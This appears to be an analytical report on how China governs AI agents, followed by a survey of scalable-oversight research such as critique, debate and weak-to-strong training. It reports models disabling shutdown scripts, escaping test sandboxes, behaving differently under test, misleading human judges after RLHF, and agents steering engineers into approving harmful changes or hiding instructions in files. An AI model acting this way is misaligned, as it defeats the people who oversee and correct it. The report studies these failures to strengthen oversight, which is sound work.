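The standards series GB/Z 185-2026 sets out a technical approach to agent identity. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that officials presented seven documents on 26 June 2026. 马, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight, on topics including identity codes, identity management, the discovery of other agents and the use of tools. According to the catalogue entry in PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), the part on identity codes provides a standard way to authenticate agents and tell them apart.

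The series is mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together, though officials also cited weak traceability as a reason for it. An identity code shows which agent acted, but not whether it should have. It could still help with containment if servers refused every agent without a valid code, because an escaped agent would then have to steal one.

The letter Z marks these texts as guiding technical documents, which companies are free to ignore. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters would be the world's first. The May policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

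China's ethics review rules require human judgement earlier, while a system is still being researched. The general measures of 2023 require committees to review ethically sensitive research. They also require a second review by outside experts for a short list of technologies, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. An agent that controls hospital equipment might need this second review, but one for a shop's servers probably would not. The trial measures of April 2026 cover AI specifically, and the May policy asks for coordination with ethics review. A committee can reject a project or require a way to stop the system, but it does not supervise the system in operation.

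| Text | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent policy of 8 May 2026 | Directs officials; no penalties of its own | Issued; agencies still have to work out the details |
| Appendix 2 of Safety Framework 3.0 | Non-binding guidance | Published on 14 September 2026 |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Voluntary technical guidance | Published |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once in force | Drafting has begun |
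| Ethics review measures | Duties for institutions that do the research | General measures since 2023, AI measures since April 2026, both on trial |

### One agent and its engineer

A hypothetical online shop shows how the controls would fit together. The shop has 200 servers and one engineer, and it wants an agent to take over routine maintenance.

1. The managers decide to use the agent. The company creates an account for it alone and names the engineer as the person responsible.
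2. The engineer decides what the agent may do. It can read logs, restart programs and install updates on test machines. It cannot reach the payment records, the backups or the system that grants permissions.
3. At three in the morning a server freezes and the agent restarts it. No person decides anything. The engineer reads the notice at breakfast and could forbid such restarts in future.
4. A week later the agent restarts the same server 40 times in an hour. A monitoring program suspends its account at a threshold that the engineer chose in advance. She finds the cause and decides whether to let the agent resume.
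5. The agent finds a security flaw in the login program and proposes a repair on all 200 servers. This is a high-risk operation, so it waits. The engineer reads the change, tries it on a test machine and decides to approve it.
6. The repair locks out some customers. The engineer decides to return to the previous version, and the backups are intact because the agent could not touch them.
7. After a year the managers decide to replace the agent. The engineer withdraws its credentials, stops its remaining processes and deletes the tasks it had scheduled.

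Throughout the year, she can also shut the agent down from a machine that it does not manage.

The agent might take 100,000 actions in that year, and people would consider only a few dozen of them individually. They can still be in control, because the engineer exercised most of her control in step 2, before the agent had acted. To do that, she needed to understand the shop's servers but didn't need to understand the agent's reasoning.

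### When the agent is the better specialist

Suppose a new version of the agent is better than any human at finding software flaws but still ordinary at the rest of the job. In step 5, it proposes 300 lines of new code to fix a flaw the engineer has never heard of. She can install the change on a test machine and check that customers can still log in, but she cannot tell whether it also creates a vulnerability that only an attacker as skilled as the agent would notice.

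She can still refuse any repair, so the company can truthfully claim that a human approved every one, but her approval is no longer informed. Refusing every repair she does not understand would also be unsafe, because it would leave real flaws for criminals to exploit.

| Control | What the engineer must understand | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Which account acted | Yes, unless the agent gets hold of another account |
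| Least privilege | What the job requires | Yes, if the agent cannot break the barrier |
| Notice after the event | What the action did | For restarts, but not for difficult code |
| Automatic suspension | What normal activity looks like | For bursts of activity, but perhaps not for one well-chosen action |
| Approval | Whether the change is safe | She can refuse, but not judge |
| Recovery | When the system last worked properly | Yes, if she notices the damage and the backups are out of reach |
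| Shutdown | That something is wrong | Yes, if the switch is out of reach and no copy runs elsewhere |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Where the agent had access | Yes, if her list is complete |

Permissions and shutdown are more reliable than approval because they depend less on understanding the agent's work. Many Chinese experts put great trust in them. According to Geopolitechs, these experts consider American accounts of runaway agents unrealistic because the accounts assume unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argue that, in practice, people can impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown.

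Recent incidents partly support limits on what AI systems can access. Biometric Update cites them as evidence that risk depends on credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. But the same incidents show that limits can fail, and that they depend on the care of the person who sets them up. OpenAI's agents escaped, and a configuration error gave Anthropic's systems internet access that they were not supposed to have.

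The engineer's agent could also find a flaw in the software that enforces a limit, but some barriers are harder to bypass. The agent cannot use a stolen password to reach a backup disk that is disconnected from the network, and some storage accepts new files but cannot erase old ones. Han Kun similarly recommends limits on robots' space, speed and force that do not depend on the model. With limits like these, the engineer does not have to convince the agent that a deletion is unwise.

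TC260 reports that some models altered or disabled a shutdown script. An agent that administers servers may well administer the one that holds the script, so the shutdown switch should be on a separate machine. The engineer also has to notice a reason to use it, and a skilled agent's mistakes may not become apparent until late. The shop has to be able to run without the agent too, because if nobody there remembers how to maintain the servers, the engineer will hesitate to switch the agent off even when she is worried.

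### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that human approval can fail even when the AI agent is not superhuman. The lawyers' guide warns that employees come to trust automation and click "confirm" mechanically. SC Media finds the same weakness among managers, who must periodically certify permissions that they did not request and do not understand.

Human approval can be worse than none when the person approving an action can't properly judge it. A Mondaq article describes an AI agent that persuades a person to take the final step, as when a coding assistant recommends a one-line fix that actually runs a malicious script. The records then show a human decision, which makes the agent's part harder to trace. In a dispute over fault, the engineer who ran the script could be blamed for a choice she was in no position to make.

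Tight permissions reduce the number of actions that people must approve. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent proposes 200 actions a day that could do serious harm. An engineer who spends eight hours reviewing them has 2.4 minutes for each. If stricter permissions rule out all but eight, she has an hour for each, which gives her time to ask a colleague or run a proper test.

This handles the problem of volume well but only partly solves the problem of skill, because an hour is no more use than two minutes if she cannot follow the code. Permissions still help in that case, because they limit the damage a wrong approval can do. If the repaired login program cannot reach the payment records, a hidden weakness in it exposes less.

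Tight permissions also leave a gap, because they usually apply to one action at a time. An agent with two seemingly harmless permissions, to read logs and to restart programs, could do far more than the engineer intended if a log contains a password. She has to consider how permissions combine, and an AI that is better than she is at finding flaws will also be better at spotting these combinations.

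One way to keep most of the benefit is to divide the job between two programs. An AI agent could search for flaws in a copy of the shop's code on a machine with no network connection. A separate, simpler program could install only the repairs that a person has released, and could not write its own. The engineer would still struggle to judge a difficult repair, but the system that understands the flaws could not act on them by itself. This works only if the two programs share no credentials and the agent cannot hide instructions in the files it produces. The second condition is hard to guarantee.

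Companies can also check whether people are still reviewing an agent's requests carefully before approving them. The Chinese lawyers recommend auditing approvals regularly and tracking, among other figures, how often people reject an agent's requests. Singapore's voluntary guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), likewise combines human approval of irreversible actions with audits of whether oversight is effective. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the agent is excellent or that the engineer reviewing its requests is inattentive. Adding a few deliberately faulty requests would help distinguish between these explanations, at least for faults that auditors know how to create.

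The mandatory standard China is drafting could settle some of what human control requires there. A requirement to show a confirmation box before every risky action would be easy to write and inspect, but a company could meet it by having an engineer approve every action without checking it. Requirements to keep backups and the off switch out of the agent's reach would be harder on developers, but an inspector could test them without knowing more about software flaws than the agent does.

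## Risk grades, testing and emergency response

In China, the decision to inspect an AI agent, for example to check whether it can reach its own off switch, depends on grades, registration and tests. Companies are supposed to grade their AI applications by risk, providers of public chatbots register their models with the CAC, and research institutes test for dangerous abilities. Only registration is compulsory, and it deals almost entirely with the content a model produces.

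### Five levels of risk

Appendix 1 of the Safety Framework 3.0 covers risk grading in only three pages of the Chinese text. TC260's principle is that people should grade a risk by an application's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, then choose countermeasures to match. The same chatbot could therefore have a higher risk grade in an emergency ward than in a video game.

OhmyNews presents the five risk levels in version 3.0 as new, but SESEC had already listed five in version 2.0. The levels create no legal duties by themselves, since the Framework is guidance. According to OhmyNews, national standards build on the Framework, industry rules add detail to the standards, and companies grade their own products accordingly. A hospital's duties would be set out in the health care rules, once those are written.

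TC260 issued a draft of the relevant national standard on 15 July 2026, as Mok (2026) records in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The fullest account in English is China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Under the draft, a developer or operator first describes the application by its sector, task (such as writing text, supporting a decision or controlling a machine) and intelligence, which includes autonomy. The developer or operator then estimates the likelihood and severity of each kind of harm, from damage to computer networks and the physical world to effects on people's thinking and on ethics. The most serious harm determines the application's overall level.

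| Level | Framework 2.0, in SESEC's translation | Draft standard, in China Briefing's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low |
| 2 | Moderate | General |
| 3 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
| 4 | Major | Major |
| 5 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |

Taking the highest level is a sensible rule. Suppose an agent that manages servers gets level 1 for four kinds of harm and level 5 for damage to networks. Its grade is 5, whereas an average of 1.8 would make the agent look harmless.

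Neither TC260's grading principle nor China Briefing's account of the draft mentions human performance. A model that beats every specialist at finding software flaws would presumably score high on intelligence, but so might a mediocre agent with high autonomy. The two need different oversight, because an engineer can still judge the mediocre agent's work. If both received the same grade, a regulator could not tell from it whether human review still worked.

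Likelihood is also hard to estimate for an event such as a lasting escape, which has no record of past cases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered an escape unlikely soon. A company that grades its own product could easily reach the same conclusion. If the possible harm is large enough, a low probability should not reduce the grade by much, but the company has an interest in giving a lower grade.

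Another weakness of the draft standard is that it grades applications. A model being tested in a laboratory has no customers and perhaps no settled purpose, so it would score low on scale and might get no grade at all. The escapes that worried the CAC's Wang Lihong happened during laboratory tests.

The final standard will probably be a recommended one. China Briefing still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark and state-owned companies to write it into their tenders. It also suggests that high grades could eventually bring heavier filing or licensing duties. The standard may take a while to finalise, as China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, 14 months after publication. The year may be a mistake, since a 60-day consultation would have ended on 13 September 2026.

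### Registration and the security assessment

Registration gives the state its most regular contact with AI developers. By the end of 2025 the CAC had registered more than 700 generative AI models, and it added 48 services in March 2026 alone, according to China Briefing. Filings under the separate algorithm rules had passed 6,000.

1. The company files its algorithm in an online registry, with the type of algorithm, its use, a self-assessment and a description for the public.
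2. It tests the model against TC260's standard for generative AI services and writes a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its user agreement.
4. The provincial office reviews the papers, questions the model itself and passes the case to the central CAC.
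5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the model's name and registration number.

TC260 first published the standard as a technical document in February 2024, and a recommended national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in training data and outputs. They cover breaches of "core socialist values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial misconduct (five), violations of individuals' rights (seven) and unreliable answers in demanding fields such as medicine (two). A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, samples at least 1,000 of them and passes if at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

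None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The drafters did ask providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help make malware or biological or chemical weapons. But they set no test for these capabilities, so a company could pass without measuring any of them.

The pass mark would also be far too lenient for such abilities. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about history but not for attempts to leave a sandbox. Even a tester who runs 1,000 trials and sees no escape can be only about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. If a company then ran the agent 10,000 times a day, the result would still be consistent with up to 30 escapes a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as under test, and TC260 itself reports that some models do not.

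Registration still helps oversight by giving the CAC a list of the companies that offer public models, a contact at each and a chance to object before launch. It has also created a small industry of intermediaries, who reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for a generative AI filing. They specialize in getting applications accepted, not in assessing what a model can do.

### Self-assessment, outside checks and sandboxes

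In comments to 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine them and make spot checks. Li also wants tests to change with the technology and continue throughout a product's life, with extra tests in an emergency.

Each layer could correct a weakness in the others. The company knows the model best, an outside tester has less reason to overstate its safety, and the regulator can punish a false report. But the layers add little if all three check for the same things. Spot checks can also cover too few models. If regulators re-examined 5 per cent of 700 models each year, they would reach each model about once every 20 years, and few models stay in use for even two. Regulators would do much better to choose models by risk, and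 they need reliable grades to do that.

Another official on the same programme, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026) warns that safety testing is getting harder and that older management methods fit AI poorly.

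The supply of outside testers is growing under state supervision. In June 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published a guide for companies that want an official qualification to provide AI security services. A qualification can keep out incompetent testers, but it also means that testers have to stay on good terms with a state body to keep their certificates.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision, usually with a limited number of users, and the regulator tolerates some mistakes. This is unrelated to the sealed test environments from which models have escaped. TC260 presents the regulatory sandbox as a way to allow trial and error while keeping risks under control. According to OhmyNews, the new Framework provides for entry criteria in each field and conditions under which participants are not liable.

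This could work well for a hospital robot, since officials would see real accidents while they were still small. It suits a model with dangerous skills less well, because even one user out of ten could use it to attack a power station, and a company promised immunity has less reason to be careful. Much depends on whether the company loses that immunity if it hides a problem, as it should.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

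The most systematic Chinese attempt to define when an AI model is too dangerous is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework is voluntary and is not part of the regulatory system. It is based on the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

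The risk grades depend on two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Below the yellow line, a model is in the green zone, where its developer may deploy it normally with continued monitoring. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

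Their testers first examined seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. In 2025 they tested recent Chinese and American models, and none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication and deception. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

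An updated report in 2026 made several of the tests harder. The testers added 17 complex scenarios to a benchmark that measures how well models exploit weaknesses in realistic computer networks. They also found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. In the deception experiments, a model became dishonest in unrelated areas when just 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was false. This makes the lack of regular tests for contaminated data, which Wang Zhiwei mentioned, look more serious.

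The testers also studied agents that change themselves by adding to their own memories and tools. They call harmful changes of this kind "mis-evolution". An agent that was safe at release may later develop a bad habit or add a risky tool, even if no one retrains the model, so testing it only before release is not enough.

The finding that no model crossed the red lines is out of date. It came from tests of models from 2025, a year before Kimi K3 got past a British test sandbox. The red lines are also not binding, because the laboratory cannot suspend another company's model and no regulator has to act on the laboratory's findings.

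Concordia AI runs a separate monitor that tracks models over time. It calculates a risk index from a model's capabilities in a dangerous field and how well its safeguards work. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported how far the highest index had risen within a year.

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over a year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50 per cent |
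| Biological risks | 38 per cent |
| Cyberattacks | 31 per cent |
| Chemical risks | 17 per cent |

The risk indices of the GPT and Claude models stayed low in every area, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined in some. So a capable model can have a low index if its safeguards are good. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change in method may account for part of the increase.

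On 10 February 2026 CAICT released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. The first version covered content, resistance to attack and applications. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, its benchmark is probably the easiest way for such tests to enter official practice. However, a company can still release a model that scores badly on it.

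According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the French AI Action Summit as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its leaders know the subject well and include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whom MIRI quotes as warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. But CnAISDA does not seem to have published test results in its own name. The published testing comes from individual institutes, and CnAISDA has no visible power to make a company submit a model.

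### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier risks, but they did not name a level of danger at which they would stop.

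Z.AI had gone further that May, when it joined a group of mostly Western companies in signing commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the French summit in February 2025. Z.AI and several others missed the deadline.

The evidence since then is mixed. Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute, an American group, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the Chinese companies it examined in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), though it noted that Z.AI had disclosed more about how it assesses risk. The same three American companies still led in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Such rankings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a Chinese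 developer that reported its tests only to the CAC would score badly however good the tests were.

Some recent steps by Chinese AI companies are more encouraging. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on cyberattacks in Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating on their goals. A worried company would take steps like these, and they require some sacrifice. But they are voluntary, so a company under pressure from a rival could drop them without breaking a rule.

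### Who could stop a model, and how fast

A computer-science paper, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, gives a theoretical reason not to rely on tests before release. It sorts safety questions by whether a procedure can answer them. Some are decidable, meaning that some method always ends with a correct yes or no, so engineers can prove safety in advance. Others are only semi-decidable. If the system is unsafe, a long enough search will show it, but if the search finds nothing, nobody knows whether the system is safe or the search was too short. At a third level, even if a system is unsafe, a search may never show it.

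The paper places today's AI below the third level. It argues that governance should shift from proof before release to control during operation, using isolation, rollback, graded permissions and, as a last resort, a civilisation-wide kill switch. The mathematics describes idealised programs, so it does not show which level a particular model belongs to. The practical advice is still sound, because any feasible test will miss some failures.

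China has begun to plan for AI emergencies. The national emergency plan that the Party leadership and the State Council revised in February 2025 mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a practice guide on emergency response, which sorts AI incidents by kind and severity and advises companies how to respond. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.

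The amended Cybersecurity Law adds little because its article on AI sets no detailed duties for companies and, according to Concordia AI, does not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. Other amendments raised penalties for mishandling data, prohibited content and illegal transfers of data abroad, according to China Briefing. A company that fails to block prohibited content may therefore face a clearer penalty than one that trains a model to break into networks and fails to secure it.

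Existing rules give officials some power to stop a model. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, regulators can order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. For a major threat to public order, the State Council can approve temporary limits on network traffic in a region, which would cut off both an escaped agent and all other users there. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

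| Who acts | What they can stop | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator | The copies it runs itself | Minutes, if someone is watching |
| Cloud company | The computing power it rents out | Minutes to hours after it accepts that there is a problem |
| CAC | A public service in China | Hours to days |
| State Council | Network traffic in a region | Hours at best |

The official routes are slow partly because officials must first hear of the problem. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. These deadlines are short for a company in a crisis, but if it took the full four hours to report, 500 agents each taking one action a minute would take 120,000 actions before the regulator received the report.

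An internal model at a laboratory is harder to deal with in an emergency than a public chatbot, because there is no public service for the CAC to suspend. China does not seem to have published a procedure for officials to halt a training run or an internal test within hours. A phone call from the CAC would probably be enough, since few Chinese executives would refuse. But the CAC would need to know which laboratory to call, and the person who answered would need to know how to stop the right machines.

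Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has made the most practical proposal. In a *People's Daily* article during the legislature's March 2026 session, he called for an AI emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills, as aisafetychina reported. He also supported regulatory sandboxes. Miao now sits on the standing committee of the CPPCC, an advisory body, so his proposal is not binding.

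Drills would be cheap and could expose faults that don't appear in any document. A drill at three in the morning would show whether the duty officer at the CAC has the right phone number, whether a cloud company accepts an order by telephone and whether a hospital can work without the model that schedules its operating theatres. It would also measure how many minutes China takes to stop a system, a figure that nobody outside the government seems to have. The figure would be most useful if some drills were unannounced.

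### Whether the evaluators are independent

Most of China's testers depend on the state, developers or both. CAICT answers to a ministry that promotes the AI industry. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and also trains its own models, so it has an interest in the reputation of Chinese models and in where the thresholds lie. Companies write the first assessment of their own products. A researcher would need some courage to publish a result showing that a leading Chinese model had failed a test for dangerous abilities while Beijing was celebrating it.

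Concordia AI describes its monitor as an independent evaluation, and its finding that safety with regard to loss of control had stagnated was unfavorable. But outside groups can usually test a model only after its public release, so the most independent evaluators tend to test last, when a dangerous model may already have many users.

Dependence on developers is equally a problem in the West. The Future of Life Institute judged in 2025 that outside reviews of frontier companies were still far from independent. To remedy this, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

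Evaluators working inside a laboratory could see a model during training, months before its release. They could read the records of failed tests and notice when a team quietly changed a safeguard. China has not proposed anything comparable, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. But evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill can still be reluctant to criticize it, and working with the engineers every day may lead them to share the engineers' view of what is normal.

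The first argument for the Chinese arrangement is that it is compulsory. A company that wants to offer a public chatbot cannot decline the CAC's assessment, whereas Anthropic could end a voluntary commitment. The Chinese system also covers hundreds of models, including those of companies that would never volunteer for evaluation. A state tester does not risk losing a developer's fees. Because the offices, forms and legal powers already exist, the CAC could add tests for cyberattacks or self-replication much faster than another country could build a compulsory system from scratch.

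This is a strong argument for the regulatory system, but a weaker one for how China uses it now. The compulsory assessment covers content, but tests for dangerous abilities are voluntary. The state also has reasons to be lenient, especially with a model that strengthens China against the United States, and the public cannot tell when it is being lenient.

The CAC could combine the two approaches by requiring the largest laboratories to admit resident evaluators, letting a second institute repeat the most important tests without seeing the first results, and publishing how many models failed. It could do this without a comprehensive AI law, though the laboratories would object to the resident evaluators.

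## Judging work that the overseer could not do

A resident evaluator with full access to a laboratory can still be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right. Developers face the same difficulty when they train the model. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for weaker overseers, human or AI, to judge the work of a more capable system.

### Training on answers that nobody can grade

Developers commonly align a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well. This method rewards the answers people prefer, and preference is a good substitute for correctness only as long as people can tell which answers are correct.

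Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems in a few minutes. Training on human feedback left the model no better at the tasks but made its mistakes harder to spot. Participants accepted 65 per cent of its wrong answers on the reading questions, up from 41 per cent before the training, and 48 per cent of its wrong programs, up from 30 per cent. The model had learned to produce answers that hurried judges approve of, although nobody had asked it to mislead them.

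The researchers could count these mistakes because they had the correct answers, which a real overseer of a superhuman system would not have. Most experiments in this field use a similar design, called sandwiching. Researchers choose tasks that experts can do and the participants cannot, have the participants act as overseers, and grade the oversight against the experts' answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. This result is encouraging, but a method that lets laypeople match experts may not let experts oversee a system that is better than they are.

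### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 and 97 do takes a few seconds. Formal proofs are also harder to find than to check, by a much wider margin.

Suppose instead that a model proposes a plan for a province's electricity supply until 2045. An engineer can check the arithmetic and whether the proposed power stations fit their sites. But the plan also depends on forecasts of demand, fuel prices and technology, which nobody can check until the years they cover have passed. Even then the province will have followed only one plan, so a blackout in 2040 would not show that another plan would have been better.

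| Task | What an overseer can check cheaply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Repair to a program | Whether it passes the tests | Faults for which nobody wrote a test |
| Summary of a long report | Whether the quotations are real | Whether it leaves out something important |
| Electricity plan until 2045 | Arithmetic, sites, legal limits | Whether the forecasts are sound |

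Work is easy to check when somebody can state in advance what counts as success and see the result soon. Critique, debate and formal verification are meant to make more tasks checkable in this way. In weak-to-strong training, the overseer will give some wrong grades, and the method depends on the stronger model learning the intended behavior despite these errors.

### AI-assisted critique

In AI-assisted critique, one model does the work, another looks for faults in it, and a person judges each reported fault instead of searching the whole work. If the reported fault is that a certain line of code lets users open other people's files, for example, a programmer can test that specific claim in a minute.

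McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic for computer code. Contractors inserted subtle faults into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each fault as if they had found it in review, so the researchers knew where the faults were and could reward the critic for finding them. When they tested the critic on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The critic also caught more faults than the reviewers did, but it invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many faults as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

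An engineer could use this method today, including on the code of an agent that maintains servers. If the critic finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that the code has none, because the critic may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Tests with inserted faults also cover only mistakes the contractors could think of.

The person judging the critiques can also fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which participants knew that a model was usually, but not always, correct. The simple forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage. In one study, showing people arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In the other, participants did research online and became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The paper also reanalyses earlier data that had looked more promising, and finds that people had probably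 done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

Oversight should at least do better than believing the model. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 answers right. A reviewer who accepts every answer judges 85 correctly. A more careful reviewer, who spots 6 of the 15 mistakes but wrongly rejects 9 correct answers, judges only 82 correctly. If a missed mistake could cause a disaster, the careful reviewer may still be preferable, because rejecting a correct answer does less harm. An overseer therefore has to decide which kind of error matters more before choosing a method.

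### Debate between models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two equally capable models should argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The developer rewards the winner. They hoped that an honest debater would have an advantage because a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

For example, one model might report the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and its opponent might say the total is false. The first model then gives a subtotal for each half, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. After ten such rounds, a single entry remains, and the judge compares that entry with its receipt instead of checking all 1,024. If the total was false, an opponent that always picks a false subtotal will end at a false entry.

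A judge who can only do a limited amount of work can check answers that have short proofs. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. By judging a debate between two perfect debaters, the same judge could in theory settle a much larger class, called PSPACE, which includes many questions about who wins a game with a limited number of moves. Real models are not perfect debaters, and few policy questions divide neatly into parts.

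*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about long stories. The debating models could read the story, while the judges saw only the models' arguments and software-verified quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Model judges reached 76 per cent, up from 48 per cent. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

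These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was access to a text they could quote, whereas a superhuman system's advantage may be skill, which it cannot quote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate worked better than having the judge answer directly. Results were mixed on tasks without this information gap.

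Another difficulty is that a dishonest debater may hide one false step in an argument of a thousand steps, where even its honest opponent cannot find it. The judge then cannot easily tell a sound argument from a broken one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on the conditions under which debate still works despite such arguments. Those conditions need testing on real engineering problems.

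### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseer with a small model to test whether a strong model that learns from a weak one's flawed judgements merely copies the flaws.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
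3. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
4. They compared it with an identical strong model that had learned from correct answers.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 84 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 80 per cent.

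On a set of language tasks, researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. When the researchers changed the training to let it keep confident answers that contradicted the weaker model's, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to alignment as companies practise it.

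The strong model can beat its teacher because it learned a good deal about the task in earlier training, and the teacher's labels only have to bring this out. GPT-4's training data included a huge amount of human writing on the subjects tested. A future system with a skill that no human has may have had no comparable training data, so the experiment could overstate how well the method would work on such a system.

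Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* lists work on a more worrying failure, "weak-to-strong deception", among notable Chinese safety papers. In these experiments, a strong student model could behave as intended on questions its weaker teacher understood and differently on those the teacher did not. The problem grew with the gap in capability between them. An average score would hide it, because the student behaves well on the questions the overseer can check.

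### Formal verification

Formal verification extends machine-checked proof from theorems to software. An engineer specifies precisely what a program must do, and a person or a model then proves that the program does it. The proof can come from a superhuman model that nobody trusts, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

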